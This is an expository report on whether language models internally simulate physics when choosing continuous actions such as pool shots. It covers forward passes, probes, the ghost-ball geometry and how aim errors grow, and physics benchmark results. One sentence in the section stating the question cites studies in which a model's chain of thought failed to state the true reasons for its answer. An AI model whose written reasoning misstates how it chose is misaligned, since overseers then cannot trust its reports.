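# Whether language models internally simulate physics to select continuous actions

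## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people now ask such programs for numbers that have to work in the physical world. *PoolBench*, a benchmark for eight-ball pool, is a clear example. The model receives a written description of the table, with the coordinates of the cue ball, the other balls and the pockets, and must return an aim angle and a cue speed. A physics engine, a program that computes how a scene changes over time, then simulates the shot.

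How does the model arrive at its two numbers? It might internally compute what several shots would do and return the best one. It might also work out the angle by geometry, follow a rule of thumb, or reproduce a learned association between how a table looks and the size of the angle. These methods can all produce the same answer, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a language model produces a number.

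### From coordinates to digits

Text enters the model as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. Model families split numbers differently. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, which LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo 2-7B split into chunks of up to three digits (271, 828, 1, the decimal point, 828, 459, 045), while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2-9B give each digit its own token. Either way, a ball's coordinate reaches the network as a short string of tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) points out that these tokens do not encode the numbers' magnitude, so the model has to learn from patterns in text how 153 differs from 154.

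The network turns each token into a vector, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Sizes vary; the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms what has arrived. Both add their result to the vector and leave the rest standing, so that, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

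h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention update + feed-forward update

This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers add to it, so if an early layer adds the distance between two balls, a later layer can use that distance. After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the last position, the only one with access to the whole text, and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

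Now suppose that the answer is to be 137 degrees and that the model uses single-digit tokens. One forward pass yields the 1. The software appends it to the text, a second pass yields the 3, and a third yields the 7. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, treat this kind of output as the repeated narrowing of an interval. If the format is three digits, the 1 confines the angle to the range from 100 to 200 degrees, the 3 confines it to 130 to 140, and the 7 to a single degree. The probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each one conditional on the digits before it:

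P(137) = P(1) × P(3, given 1) × P(7, given 1 and 3)

A model that writes a number as three digits, one at a time, can distinguish a thousand values, and any finer detail is lost to rounding. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) also uses a fixed width, so that the order of the digit strings matches the order of the numbers. A model that answers in ordinary prose has no fixed width, so a leading 1 could be the start of 1.4 or 13.7, and only the following tokens settle the scale.

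The model outputs the digit that affects the aim most first. If it answers immediately, the computation that selects this digit, including any simulation, happens within one forward pass. Later passes can use everything the earlier ones computed, but they cannot change the first digit. If the tokenizer has a token for 137, a single pass produces the whole-degree part of the angle.

### Answering at once and writing first

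A model can write a chain of thought before it gives the angle. In this text it notes the positions, works out a line from the target ball to the pocket, and perhaps compares two pockets. Writing the text lets the model do more computation in sequence. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a longer description of the table gives the network more to process in parallel but no additional sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that depth grows only when the model produces a token and reads it back in. Writing a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes in sequence, and the tokens carry intermediate results from each pass to the next.

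Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, draw the same contrast for transformers, the network design with the layers just described. Some answer immediately after reading their input, while others first generate intermediate tokens and then condition their answer on them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes the benefit of intermediate tokens as an ability to do serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the step before. Following a ball around a table moment by moment is serial because the ball's path after the second cushion depends on how it left the first. A formula that gives the end point directly avoids some of those steps.

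A model's prediction of the shot could be in its text, where anyone can read it, or in its hidden states, which can only be read with special tools. A model could also have a prediction in each, and the two need not agree.

### Actions and their outcomes

A continuous action is one specified by real numbers. *SimLM* (2023) describes a pool shot with five: a speed between 0 and 5, a direction between 0 and 360 degrees, a tilt of the cue between 0 and 90 degrees, and two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, for the spot where the cue meets the ball. PoolBench requires only the direction and the speed. A chess player can compare every legal move because the list is finite. A system choosing a pool shot can't try every angle, so it has to propose a few candidates or produce the right one directly.

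*Pooltool* (Kiefl, 2024), a Python package for realistic billiards simulation, is an example of a physics engine. If the cue hits the middle of the ball at half a metre per second, the program computes that the ball sets off at about 0.88 metres per second, then computes the rest of the shot. The engine is separate from the language model and simulates every shot, whether or not the model simulated it before answering.

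A physics engine is one sort of forward model, the general term for anything that takes a state and an action and returns the resulting state. The term has a long history in the study of movement. Wolpert and Kawato (1998), in *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control*, write it as

next state = f(current state, command)

and give the case of the arm, where a forward model takes the present position and velocity together with a motor command and predicts the position and velocity that follow. Forward models can be rough. A pool player who pictures where the cue ball will come to rest is using one, without solving any equations.

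The player's actual difficulty runs the other way. The state of the table is known, the wanted outcome is a ball in the corner pocket, and the missing item is the action. This is an inverse problem, and Wolpert and Kawato write its solution as

command = g(desired next state, current state)

with the warning that g need not be unique and need not exist for every desired state. Pool shows both complications. The same ball may go in directly or off a cushion, at any of a range of speeds, and sometimes other balls block every path to it.

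There are two broad ways to solve such a problem. One is to search with a forward model by trying an action, looking at the predicted outcome, and adjusting the action before trying again. The other is to use g itself, as a formula or a learned mapping from situation to action, without predicting outcomes. Wolpert and Kawato observe that learning g from experience is awkward. A learner can check a forward model by comparing its prediction with what then happened, but checking an inverse model like g in the same way requires the correct command, which is what the model is meant to produce.

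### Looking inside the network

To find out whether a network holds a quantity, researchers train a probe, a small model that estimates the quantity from hidden states. They might run the language model on a thousand pool tables, record the hidden state at the same layer and token position for each, and fit a weighted sum of its entries to the distance between the cue ball and the target. Then they test the same weights on tables not used in the fitting. If the estimates are good there too, that layer carries information about the distance. A network can hold a quantity that has no influence on its answer, so this result doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

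The choice of token also matters. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, ask the language model Qwen3-14B to forecast the positions of masses joined by springs. They record the residual stream at the token just before each number the model generates, because any information that shapes the first digit must reach that position. They then correlate single entries of the hidden state with physical quantities such as energy, a simpler check than training a probe.

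Showing that a quantity has an effect requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing something and observing what else changes. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give a model the sum 347 + 231, whose answer is 578. As the model processes it, they replace the activations of one group of neurons with those from another sum, 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. The output becomes 573, which keeps the hundreds and tens digits of the original answer but has the last digit of the other. This is evidence that those neurons help to set the last digit. One can also intervene on the scene, for example by moving the target ball two centimetres, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the aim angle shifts by the amount the geometry requires.

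### Acting once and acting repeatedly

Pool is also useful here because the player can't adjust the shot once the cue has struck. Control engineers call this open-loop control, which *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) sums up as "make a plan and execute it". In closed-loop control, the controller repeatedly compares the actual result with the desired one and acts on the difference.

A pole balanced upright on a cart shows why the difference matters. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Example*, one could in principle plan the cart's movements in advance, given exact knowledge of the dynamics and of every outside disturbance, an assumption it calls unreasonable. Small errors grow too fast. For a pole with an effective length of one metre on a cart that stays still, the lecture's equation turns a lean of a tenth of a degree into one of more than twenty degrees in about two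 seconds. The practical remedy is to measure the angle constantly and set the cart's acceleration from it:

acceleration = K₁ × angle + K₂ × rate of change of the angle

With suitable values for the two constants, this rule keeps the pole up. It maps the present situation to an action without predicting what the pole will do next, and frequent corrections fix the errors that result. A pool shot can't be corrected once the ball is moving, so choosing the right angle requires some source of information, before the shot, about which angles lead to which outcomes.

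A system trained with the help of a forward model does not necessarily run one when it acts. In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, Jordan and Jacobs trained a neural network controller to balance a pole on a cart with real-valued forces. A second network learned to predict, from the state and the force, how soon the pole would fall or the cart would reach the end of its track, and the training procedure used those predictions to adjust the controller. The controller itself computed each force from the current state.

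### The question

The question is whether a language model that receives a scene and returns a continuous action computes, in its own activations, what a possible action would cause, and whether the result determines which action it returns. This report calls that process internal simulation. The model could instead use a closed-form calculation, which gets the answer from a formula without computing the motion in between; a rule of thumb, such as hitting harder when the ball is farther away; or a direct mapping, a learned association from situation to action that predicts no outcome. A simulation that the model writes out in its chain of thought or hands over to a physics engine is not internal in this sense, even if it produces an excellent shot.

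The question is about what happens inside the network, so whether a shot succeeds doesn't answer it. A model can pot a ball without simulating physics, either through a short trigonometric calculation or because the layout resembles one in its training data. It can also simulate the shot and still miss, because the simulation had the friction wrong or because the simulation was accurate but the software sampled an unlikely digit.

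The answer would help predict how a model will handle unfamiliar scenes. A system that computes the consequences of an action could in principle adjust for a sloping table or a heavier ball, whereas a learned mapping depends on how closely the new scene resembles past cases. The answer also affects how far people can trust the model's written reasoning as an account of its choice. He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chains of thought often failed to state the true reasons for an answer.

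## Calculating an action with formulas, and how precise it must be

A model trained on physics textbooks could find an action the way a student does, by choosing a formula and putting in the numbers. For some tasks, this gives the correct angle without predicting how things move. The formula also shows how accurate the final number must be, whatever method produces it.

### A launch on flat ground

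A ball leaves the ground at speed v and at an angle θ above the horizontal. If the ground is flat and the air has no effect, the ball lands at a distance of

range = v² sin(2θ) / g

where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 m/s². The formula gives the outcome of an action without following the flight. Turned round, it gives the action for a wanted outcome:

θ = ½ arcsin(g × range / v²)

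For a speed of 10 m/s and a target 8 m away, the fraction in brackets is 0.784. This is the sine of both 51.6° and 128.4°, so the ball hits the target if it leaves at half of either angle, 25.8° or 64.2°. For a target beyond 10.2 m, the fraction is greater than 1 and no angle works at that speed.

The range changes with the angle at a rate of 2v² cos(2θ)/g metres per radian. At 25.8° this is about 22 cm per degree, so if the ball has to land within 3 cm of the target, the angle can be off by only 0.14°. Close to 45° the cosine is nearly zero, so small errors in the angle hardly change the range. A ball thrown at 8.85 m/s and 45° also travels 8 m, but a 1° error shortens the throw by only 5 mm. The speed still matters, since a ball thrown 1% too fast lands about 16 cm too far. Many combinations of speed and angle hit the target, but they differ in how much error they allow, and the range formula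 alone doesn't determine which one to use.

### The ghost ball

When one pool ball hits another, the second sets off along the line joining their centres, as long as friction between them is negligible. To send the object ball, the one the player wants to pot, towards a pocket, the cue ball must touch it on the side directly opposite that pocket. Players imagine a ball sitting at the point of contact and call it the ghost ball. Its centre is

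G = O − 2R(P − O)/|P − O|

where O is the centre of the object ball, P is the pocket and R is the radius of a ball. The expression (P − O)/|P − O| is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the object ball to the pocket, and 2R is the distance between the centres of two touching balls. The player aims from the cue ball to G.

If the cue ball is at (0, 0), the object ball at (1, 0) and the pocket at (1.6, 0.45), all in metres, then the pocket is 0.75 m from the object ball in the direction (0.8, 0.6). With a ball radius of 0.0286 m, G is 0.0572 m back from the object ball along that line, at (0.9542, −0.0343). The aim angle is the arctangent of −0.0343/0.9542, or about −2.06°.

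The calculation works backwards from the pocket, without trying an angle and computing where the ball would go. A network that did this internally would therefore be using a closed-form calculation. The calculation also doesn't include speed, so a model that relied on the ghost ball alone would give the same angle for a soft shot and a hard one.

Now suppose the aim is slightly off. Let d be the distance between the two balls and ε the angle between the aim and the straight line to the object ball. The cue ball's path passes the object ball's centre at a distance of d sin ε. At contact the centres are 2R apart, so the same distance equals 2R sin c, where c is the cut angle, the angle between the cue ball's path and the direction in which the object ball leaves. Therefore

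sin c = d sin ε / (2R)

Measured from the line between the balls, the object ball leaves at an angle of c − ε. Differentiating shows how much this direction changes for each degree of aim:

d cos(ε) / (2R cos c) − 1

In the example, ε is 2.06° and c is 38.9°, which gives a factor of about 21, so an aim error of 0.1° sends the object ball about 2° off course. If the ball can arrive up to 3 cm to either side of the pocket's center and still go in, the object ball's direction can be off by up to 2.3°, and the aim by roughly 0.1°.

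The factor grows with the cut angle and with the distance between the balls. At a distance of one metre, it is about 16 when the three points are in line and about 66 when the cut angle is 75°. A long thin cut therefore leaves very little room for error.

### What rounding does

If the model answers in whole degrees, the −2.06° in the example becomes −2°, and the object ball still goes in, less than 2 cm off the centre of the pocket. This is luck, because the angles that work span about 0.2° and whole degrees are 1° apart, so rounding would leave only about one in five shots of this difficulty on target. Moving the object ball up by one centimetre, to (1, 0.01), changes the correct aim to −1.43°. A model that rounds this to −1° misses the pocket by about 11 cm, although its method was right.

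Rounding an intermediate result can also cause a miss. If a model writes down the ghost ball's position to the nearest centimetre, as (0.95, −0.03), and then takes the arctangent, it gets −1.81° and misses by about 7 cm. Rounding the position to the nearest millimetre is accurate enough. A model may shorten intermediate results in its chain of thought because people usually write them with few digits.

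One decimal place would be enough for this shot, but some shots need more. *pix2pockets* (2025), a system that suggests pool shots from a photograph, lets its agents choose from 36,000 angles, one every 0.01°, because coarser steps lowered performance. It uses only 30 values for the power of the shot. An angle this precise can take five digits to write in degrees, and the last digits can affect whether the ball goes in.

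This makes it hard to rely on a learned association between layouts and angles, which would have to be accurate to within a tenth of a degree on tables absent from its training data. *Learning High-Risk High-Precision Motion Control* (2026) shows the same difficulty in training. Its agent chooses the angle of a simulated shot at constant force, and the reward, plotted over the possible angles, has narrow peaks and ridges. Most positions have more than one good angle, and the average of two good angles is usually a bad one, so a system that blends the shots it has learned can miss.

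### Chains of collisions

Each further collision multiplies the error. Suppose the object ball has to hit another ball half a metre farther on, in a straight line, and that ball has to reach a pocket 0.75 m away. The object ball now acts as the cue ball, so the same expression gives a factor of 0.5/0.0572 − 1, or about 7.7. A small aim error is about 165 times as large by the time it reaches the last ball, which cuts the tolerance from 0.1° to about 0.014°.

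Kantor (2026) took this to an extreme in *One Shot, Twenty-One Balls*, proving that a single stroke can pocket all 21 object balls in an idealised model of snooker. In his layout the cue ball strikes every object ball itself, and the stroke consists of 61 events (21 collisions between balls, 19 cushion contacts and 21 pocketings). The proof uses interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed lower and upper bounds for every number, so rounding can't invalidate the result. The directions that produce this sequence span 9.481 × 10⁻⁴³ radians, so writing one down takes more than forty decimal places.

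The size of this window follows from the collisions. Most of them are thin cuts, which cost the cue ball little speed. If the cue ball arrives at a collision slightly to one side of its intended path, it leaves in a slightly wrong direction, and by the next ball the sideways error has grown by a factor of about

0.975 ℓ / (2R cos θ)

where ℓ is the distance to the next ball, θ is the cut angle and 0.975 comes from the slight loss of speed in the collision. Over the first twenty collisions these factors run from 16.8 to 240, and their product is 6.7 × 10³⁸. With the first run to the balls and the last ball's path to its pocket included, the error comes to about 3.2 × 10⁴⁰ metres per radian of aim. The last ball has to pass through a gap about 3 cm wide, and dividing the gap by that figure gives the window.

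A stroke can involve many balls without being this delicate. Kantor also found a layout in which the cue ball strikes twelve balls directly and object balls that are already moving strike the other nine. No ball is more than three collisions from the cue ball. The window for this layout is at least 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ radians wide, or about 0.05°, so an angle given in degrees to two decimal places can fall within it.

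To build the long chain, he first computed all the positions with closed-form formulas and placed the balls at once, but the cue ball's calculated path drifted away from the simulated one as cushion contacts accumulated. He succeeded by adding one ball at a time in a simulator and recomputing the whole stroke each time. Even then, his first complete layout depended on the computer's usual precision of about sixteen digits. When replayed with eighty digits, it followed the plan for only nine events and pocketed four balls.

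### Where usable formulas run out

In Kantor's model, the motion between two events has an exact formula, but it is difficult to know which event comes next. To find out, a program has to calculate when each moving ball would reach every other ball, cushion and pocket, take the earliest of those times, update the positions and repeat. Someone who already knows the order of events can combine the steps into one long expression. But finding the order for a new table requires computing the motion in between, which makes the calculation a forward model.

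The ghost-ball method leaves out some effects that occur on real tables. Friction between the balls drags the object ball slightly off the line of centres, an effect players call throw. If throw turned the object ball by three degrees in the worked example, the ball would arrive about 4 cm from its intended point and miss. The player could correct for this by changing the aim by about 0.14°, but would first need to know the amount of throw, which depends on speed and spin. A cue ball may also slide before it rolls, and sidespin changes how it comes off a cushion. Sliding, rolling and rebounding can each have their own formula, but the player still has to work out when one phase ends and the next begins.

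Some situations have no agreed answer even in principle. When the cue ball hits a rack of touching balls, several contacts happen at once, and the laws for collisions between two balls don't determine the result. Kantor's model leaves this case undefined, so he separates the balls by half a millimetre in the opening position. Air resistance causes a milder problem for the launch. If drag grows with the square of the speed, the range has no simple closed formula, so people usually compute the flight in small steps.

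These complications affect which shots succeed. *CueTip* (2025), a pool assistant that explains its suggestions, uses a simulator with friction, spin and soft cushions. Of the features its rules describe, blocked paths, collisions of several balls and bounces off several cushions correlated most negatively with potting success. So a model that could apply only the ghost-ball method could calculate many of the easier shots but few of the hard ones.

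### From knowing a law to choosing an action

Solving a physics exam problem and choosing a pool shot both require a correct number, and finding it takes several abilities that can fail separately. A model may be able to state the law, for example that a struck ball leaves along the line of centres. It also has to set up the equation, which in pool means putting the ghost ball on the correct side of the object ball and noticing any ball in the way. Then it has to compute the angle accurately enough to get −2.06° instead of −1.81°. When nobody has supplied an equation or said what to solve for, it also has to choose an action, which includes picking a ball and a pocket, deciding which effects it can ignore, and preferring a shot that still works with small errors.

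*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from science olympiads, includes an example of a model setting up a problem wrongly. On a mechanics problem from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, GPT-5 wrote detailed equations and its algebra was fluent, but it missed a constraint on the total force and so analysed the wrong physical situation. An expert grader gave it no points on the two parts affected.

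### Textbook and olympiad physics in 2026

On problems that come with a clear question and a definite answer, the best models now make few mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check six benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do badly. Many of the supposed errors came from wrong reference answers, vague questions or automatic graders that failed to recognise a correct answer. The experts repaired or removed the faulty questions and corrected the grading. The scores of GPT-5.6-Sol, in per cent and averaged over several attempts, changed as follows:

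| Benchmark | Content | Before | After | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | undergraduate physics | 83.0 | 92.1 | 100, 82 |
| PHYBench | problems up to olympiad level | 26.5 | 90.2 | 100, 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | advanced exercises | 13.0 | 94.6 | 100, 74 |
| HLE-Physics | physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3 | 78.7 | 202, 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | theory of condensed matter | 61.0 | 87.2 | 50, 49 |
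| CritPt | advanced problems across physics | 32.3 | 87.5 | 70, 54 |

Claude Fable 5 scored between 76% and 88% on the corrected sets. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the auditors reviewed 152 cases scored as failures and attributed only four to the model.

These tests accept a formula as an answer, without requiring a decimal number, as one of the graders' mistakes shows. In the problem, three balls touch on a smooth surface, a rope holds them together, and a fourth ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope, given the weight P of each ball. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The original grader gave it no credit, although the reference answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity. The corrected grading accepts either expression.

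Some language models also score highly on Physics Olympiad exams. Zhao and colleagues gave fourteen models the theory paper of the International Physics Olympiad held in July 2026, and six of them scored 29.75 out of 30. Four models got full marks on the 2026 USA Physics Olympiad. A year earlier, *Physics Supernova*, an AI agent system, placed 14th of 406 contestants on the international theory paper with 23.5 points. Results vary by exam, and on the 2025 European Physics Olympiad the fourteen models scored between 8.2 and 23.6 out of 30. None of the models took the experimental papers, which require physical apparatus.

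If a formula can produce an action, these results make it plausible that the model used the formula to choose it. A model that can solve olympiad mechanics problems has enough knowledge of physics to derive the launch angle and the ghost-ball position, at least when it can write out its reasoning.

### Invented physical worlds

We can't tell from high scores on familiar physics problems how much a model is recalling from its training. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, therefore described worlds with different physical laws and asked models to discover those laws. In one of these worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. A block there reaches its full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. Its speed is proportional to the force and inversely proportional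 to its mass.

The model never receives the law. In the first stage, it gets twelve plain descriptions of events that follow the law and has to propose rules that explain them, without using words such as "velocity", "mass" or "friction". In a new session, it rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them. In a third session, it uses those rules to predict new cases. In the F = mv world, a stone dropped from twice the height takes twice as long to land, compared with about 1.4 times as long under ordinary gravity. In the last stage, the model reviews its work for errors. Two language models judged each stage, and a human audit settled their disagreements.

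Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in every world. In the F = mv world, 6 of the 15 runs passed overall. Another three, all by GPT-5.5, failed only because the model presented its rules in a redundant or disorganised way. On physical content alone, 9 runs passed: all five by GPT-5.5, three by Claude and one by Gemini. In its other four runs, Gemini brought back ordinary physics when it proposed its rules. The models also made 45 numerical predictions, none of which combined the correct direction of a change with a size taken from ordinary physics.

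A world based on Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster, also gave 6 passes out of 15. The hardest world, which Zhang called Decay World, gave none. In it, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were correct, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size.

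Most of these errors occurred because the model assumed that energy was the quantity that decayed and calculated everything else from it. For a weight on a spring, energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude. If the amplitude itself loses 1% per second, a swing of 10 cm shrinks to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, which matches the information the model was given. If energy loses 1% per second instead, the swing is still about 6 cm after the same time. In some runs, the model carried a faulty rule forward from an earlier stage, but three runs had passed both earlier stages and still failed at prediction.

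Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, and the tests involve words and ratios instead of actions. But to choose an action, a model must get the size of a change right as well as its direction. In the pool example, moving the object ball by one centimetre changed the correct aim by 0.63°. A model that shifted its aim in the right direction by only half that amount would miss the pocket by about 9 cm.

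### What exam success leaves untested

The writer of an exam problem has already decided which effects matter, named the quantities and made sure that an answer exists. Ansari and colleagues treated it as a fault in a question if the answer depended on an assumption that the text did not settle. A player choosing a shot often has to fill in such assumptions, for example by guessing how much the cloth slows a ball.

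In olympiads, a correct set-up can earn points even if the final value is wrong, whereas a physics engine runs only the number it receives. A model can therefore have the right method and still fail the task. For example, *PoolBench* explains the ghost-ball method in its prompt, but the models it tested potted no balls.

Exam scores also don't show what a network can compute in one forward pass, because the models could write long solutions and, on some benchmarks, use tools. The scores don't separate formulas from simulation either, since a student can derive the answers to most exam problems on paper. Simple pool shots have the same limitation, because the ghost-ball formula is enough to explain them. Shots with strong throw or several contacts are more informative, because the formula gives the wrong angle for them or none at all.

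## What would count as an internal simulation

The ghost-ball formula and a full simulation can give the same aim, so telling them apart requires a definition of internal simulation that a capable network could fail to meet. The more common term "world model" is too loose for this. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply it to models of how an environment changes, to video generators, to learned simulators, and to models that predict observations and actions together.

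### Five conditions

A network that chooses a pool shot by internal simulation does the following:

1. It encodes the state of the scene, such as the positions of the balls and pockets.
2. It updates that state by something like the true dynamics, so that it represents what happens after the stroke.
3. It does so for a candidate action, before it has settled on one.
4. Its predicted outcome changes correctly when the scene changes.
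5. It uses the predicted outcome to choose the action.

The third condition requires the network to predict what would happen if the player took one shot rather than another. Encoding positions and dynamics isn't enough. In the spring experiment by Song, Bae and colleagues, for example, the model forecast motion but had no action to choose.

The fourth condition excludes memorised outcomes. Suppose a network has learned that a gentle stroke from a certain layout puts the ball in the corner pocket. If someone moves the object ball by a centimetre and the predicted outcome stays the same, the network is recalling a result instead of working it out. The phrase "something like the true dynamics" allows a rough simulation, but the prediction still has to change in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

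A network can also predict an outcome without using the prediction to choose its action. It might have learned to forecast collisions because its training text describes them, while a separate part of the network sets the angle. To show that the prediction matters, researchers have to change the predicted outcome inside the network and check whether the angle changes. The prediction can affect most of the aim only if it forms before the model writes the first digit of the angle.

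### Choosing by outcome and choosing directly

The selection rule for internal simulation is

a* = argmax over a of score(F(s, a))

where s is the scene, a is a candidate action, F is the forward model, and the score rates the outcome, for example by how close the object ball comes to the pocket. "Argmax" means the action with the highest score. In practice, a system compares only a few candidates. In the worked example from the previous section, an aim of −1.5° sends the object ball about 14 cm wide of the pocket's centre, −2.0° sends it less than 2 cm wide, and −2.5° sends it about 13 cm wide on the other side. A network that computed these three outcomes would return −2.0°.

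The alternative is a policy,

a = π(s)

which goes from scene to action with no F in between. From the outside, the two can be identical, since a network could learn to reproduce a simulator's choices without running one. The difference lies in how the network computes the action, and behaviour reveals it only indirectly, mostly through the mistakes the network makes in unfamiliar scenes.

One way to compute π is a closed-form calculation, such as the ghost-ball construction. Another is a direct mapping that uses no geometry and handles new layouts by blending similar cases.

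A rule of thumb uses one or two features of the scene and ignores the rest. The best-known example comes from baseball, where an outfielder has to reach the spot where a high ball will come down. The player can do this with the gaze heuristic, which means watching the ball and adjusting one's running to control how the angle of gaze changes. If a ball is flying straight towards a player who already stands at the landing point, and air resistance is negligible, then

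tan(gaze angle) = g t / (2u)

where t is the time since the hit and u is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent rises at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. Someone who runs so as to keep the rise steady arrives where the ball does without ever predicting where that is.

This rule depends on constant feedback, which a pool player doesn't have, so rules of thumb for pool have to set the aim before the shot. One is the half-ball hit, in which the player aims the centre of the cue ball at the edge of the object ball, giving a cut angle of 30° at any distance. In the example, that means an aim of −1.64°, which misses by about 11 cm. A model that relied on the half-ball hit would be detectable because it would return half-ball aims for a whole range of cuts.

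### One shot under three changes

For the same shot, asking for the softest stroke that still pots the ball gives the speed a correct value, as well as the angle. The table shows what each account predicts when someone changes the scene.

| Account | Cloth friction doubles | A ball appears 4 cm beside the object ball's path | A ball in a far corner moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal simulation | same aim, about 41% more speed | drops this shot and looks for one that works | no change beyond noise |
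| Closed-form calculation | same aim, 41% more speed if the formula includes friction | same aim, unless the model also checks for obstructions | no change |
| Rule of thumb | same aim, same speed or a habitual increase | same aim, unless a rule covers blocked paths | no change |
| Direct mapping | no reliable change unless the training data varied friction | drifts towards shots that went with similar layouts | aim may shift |

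The 41% comes from the distance a rolling ball covers before it stops, v²/(2μg), where μ measures the resistance of the cloth. If μ doubles, the ball needs √2 times the speed, or about 41% more, to travel equally far. The same factor applies to the cue ball before the collision, so the whole stroke must be faster by that factor. A physics student could get this number from the formula, so a correct answer is evidence against a direct mapping or a rule of thumb but doesn't favour simulation over calculation.

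Friction between the balls better distinguishes a simulation from the ghost-ball formula. A simulation that includes friction would correct the aim for throw, the deflection friction causes in the object ball's path, while the plain formula gives the same angle as without friction and misses.

In the second change, the new ball is close enough to the path that the object ball clips it and turns by about 46°. Two balls touch when their centres are 5.72 cm apart, so a model can detect the obstruction with simple geometry, by measuring the new ball's distance from the path. This rules out the shot, but to find out whether another stroke would send a ball into a pocket off the obstruction, the model would have to work out the collision.

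A sharper test is to move the new ball towards the path a centimetre at a time, starting 15 cm away. A model that uses simulation or geometry should keep the same aim until the distance falls below 5.72 cm, then change its plan abruptly. A model that blends remembered layouts would tend to shift its aim gradually. Language models can also change their answers when only the wording changes, so an experimenter would first need to repeat the original question several times to see how much the aim varies when the layout stays the same.

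Correct answers alone don't show that a system simulates physics, because other methods can produce the same answers. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) discusses experiments in which people predict the flight of a pendulum bob after someone cuts the string. A physics engine and an analytic expression give the same flight, so the predictions can't show which method was used. Response times might help distinguish the methods. The paper describes a study by Schwartz and Black in which people judged whether marks on two gears would meet. Those who pictured the gears turning were expected to take longer when the gears had farther to turn, while those who compared distances along the rims were not, and the data largely agreed. This evidence isn't available within one forward pass of a language model, because the number of layers is fixed, so the alternative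 is to examine the hidden states.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a network simulates the shot but gets the object ball's direction wrong by 5° on average, when the pocket allows an error of 2.3°. If the errors were independent and centred on the right answer, averaging four runs would halve the average error to 2.5°, which is still too much for a reliable pot. The process would still count as internal simulation if the predicted outcomes affected the choice, but it wouldn't explain an accurate aim. The network could use the simulation to choose between two pockets and a formula to calculate the exact angle. The two parts of the decision would have different explanations, each needing its own evidence. If the simulation were so noisy that the network had learned to ignore it, it would not meet the fifth condition.

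A simulation can also leave out part of the scene. A network that follows only the cue ball and the object ball is still simulating those two balls. Leaving out the rest is harmless when nothing else is in the way, and physics engines make similar simplifications. But if the object ball goes on to hit another ball, the network should handle the first collision well and miss the second.

The hardest case to classify is a network that predicts the ball's final position directly from the scene and a candidate action. *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, a textbook chapter by Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, treats intermediate states as essential to simulation. Davis and Marcus also count a prediction without step-by-step computation as a shortcut. But step size is a matter of degree. Davis and Marcus point out that an engine for a bouncing ball can go from one bounce to the next with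 hardly any calculation in between.

Whether a network compares predicted outcomes and whether it computes the states along the way are separate questions. A network that predicts the end state directly for several candidate angles and returns the best angle is using a forward model to choose. This is internal simulation in the broad sense defined at the start, even if the forward model is a formula such as the one for the range of a throw. *Stepwise simulation* is a narrower term for the case where the network also computes the states in between. The distinction affects what to expect in new scenes. A stepwise simulator can handle an added collision by applying the same update once more, whereas a network that has learned to predict the end state directly may have no computation that covers the collision.

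### The debate about people

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about people. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that people have an "intuitive physics engine". Like the physics engine in a video game, it would hold a three-dimensional model of the objects and update it in short time steps. It would run several times with slightly different starting positions and forces, because people never perceive a scene with perfect accuracy.

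In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's predictions. The correlation was only 0.64 for an exact simulation with no uncertainty, partly because some delicately balanced towers stood even though people expected them to fall. When the researchers made some blocks ten times heavier than others, the correlation was 0.80 for a model that took weight into account and 0.63 for one that ignored it. In another experiment, people judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off a table after a bump. The correlation with their judgments was 0.89 for the full model and 0.68 for a version that ignored obstacles on the table.

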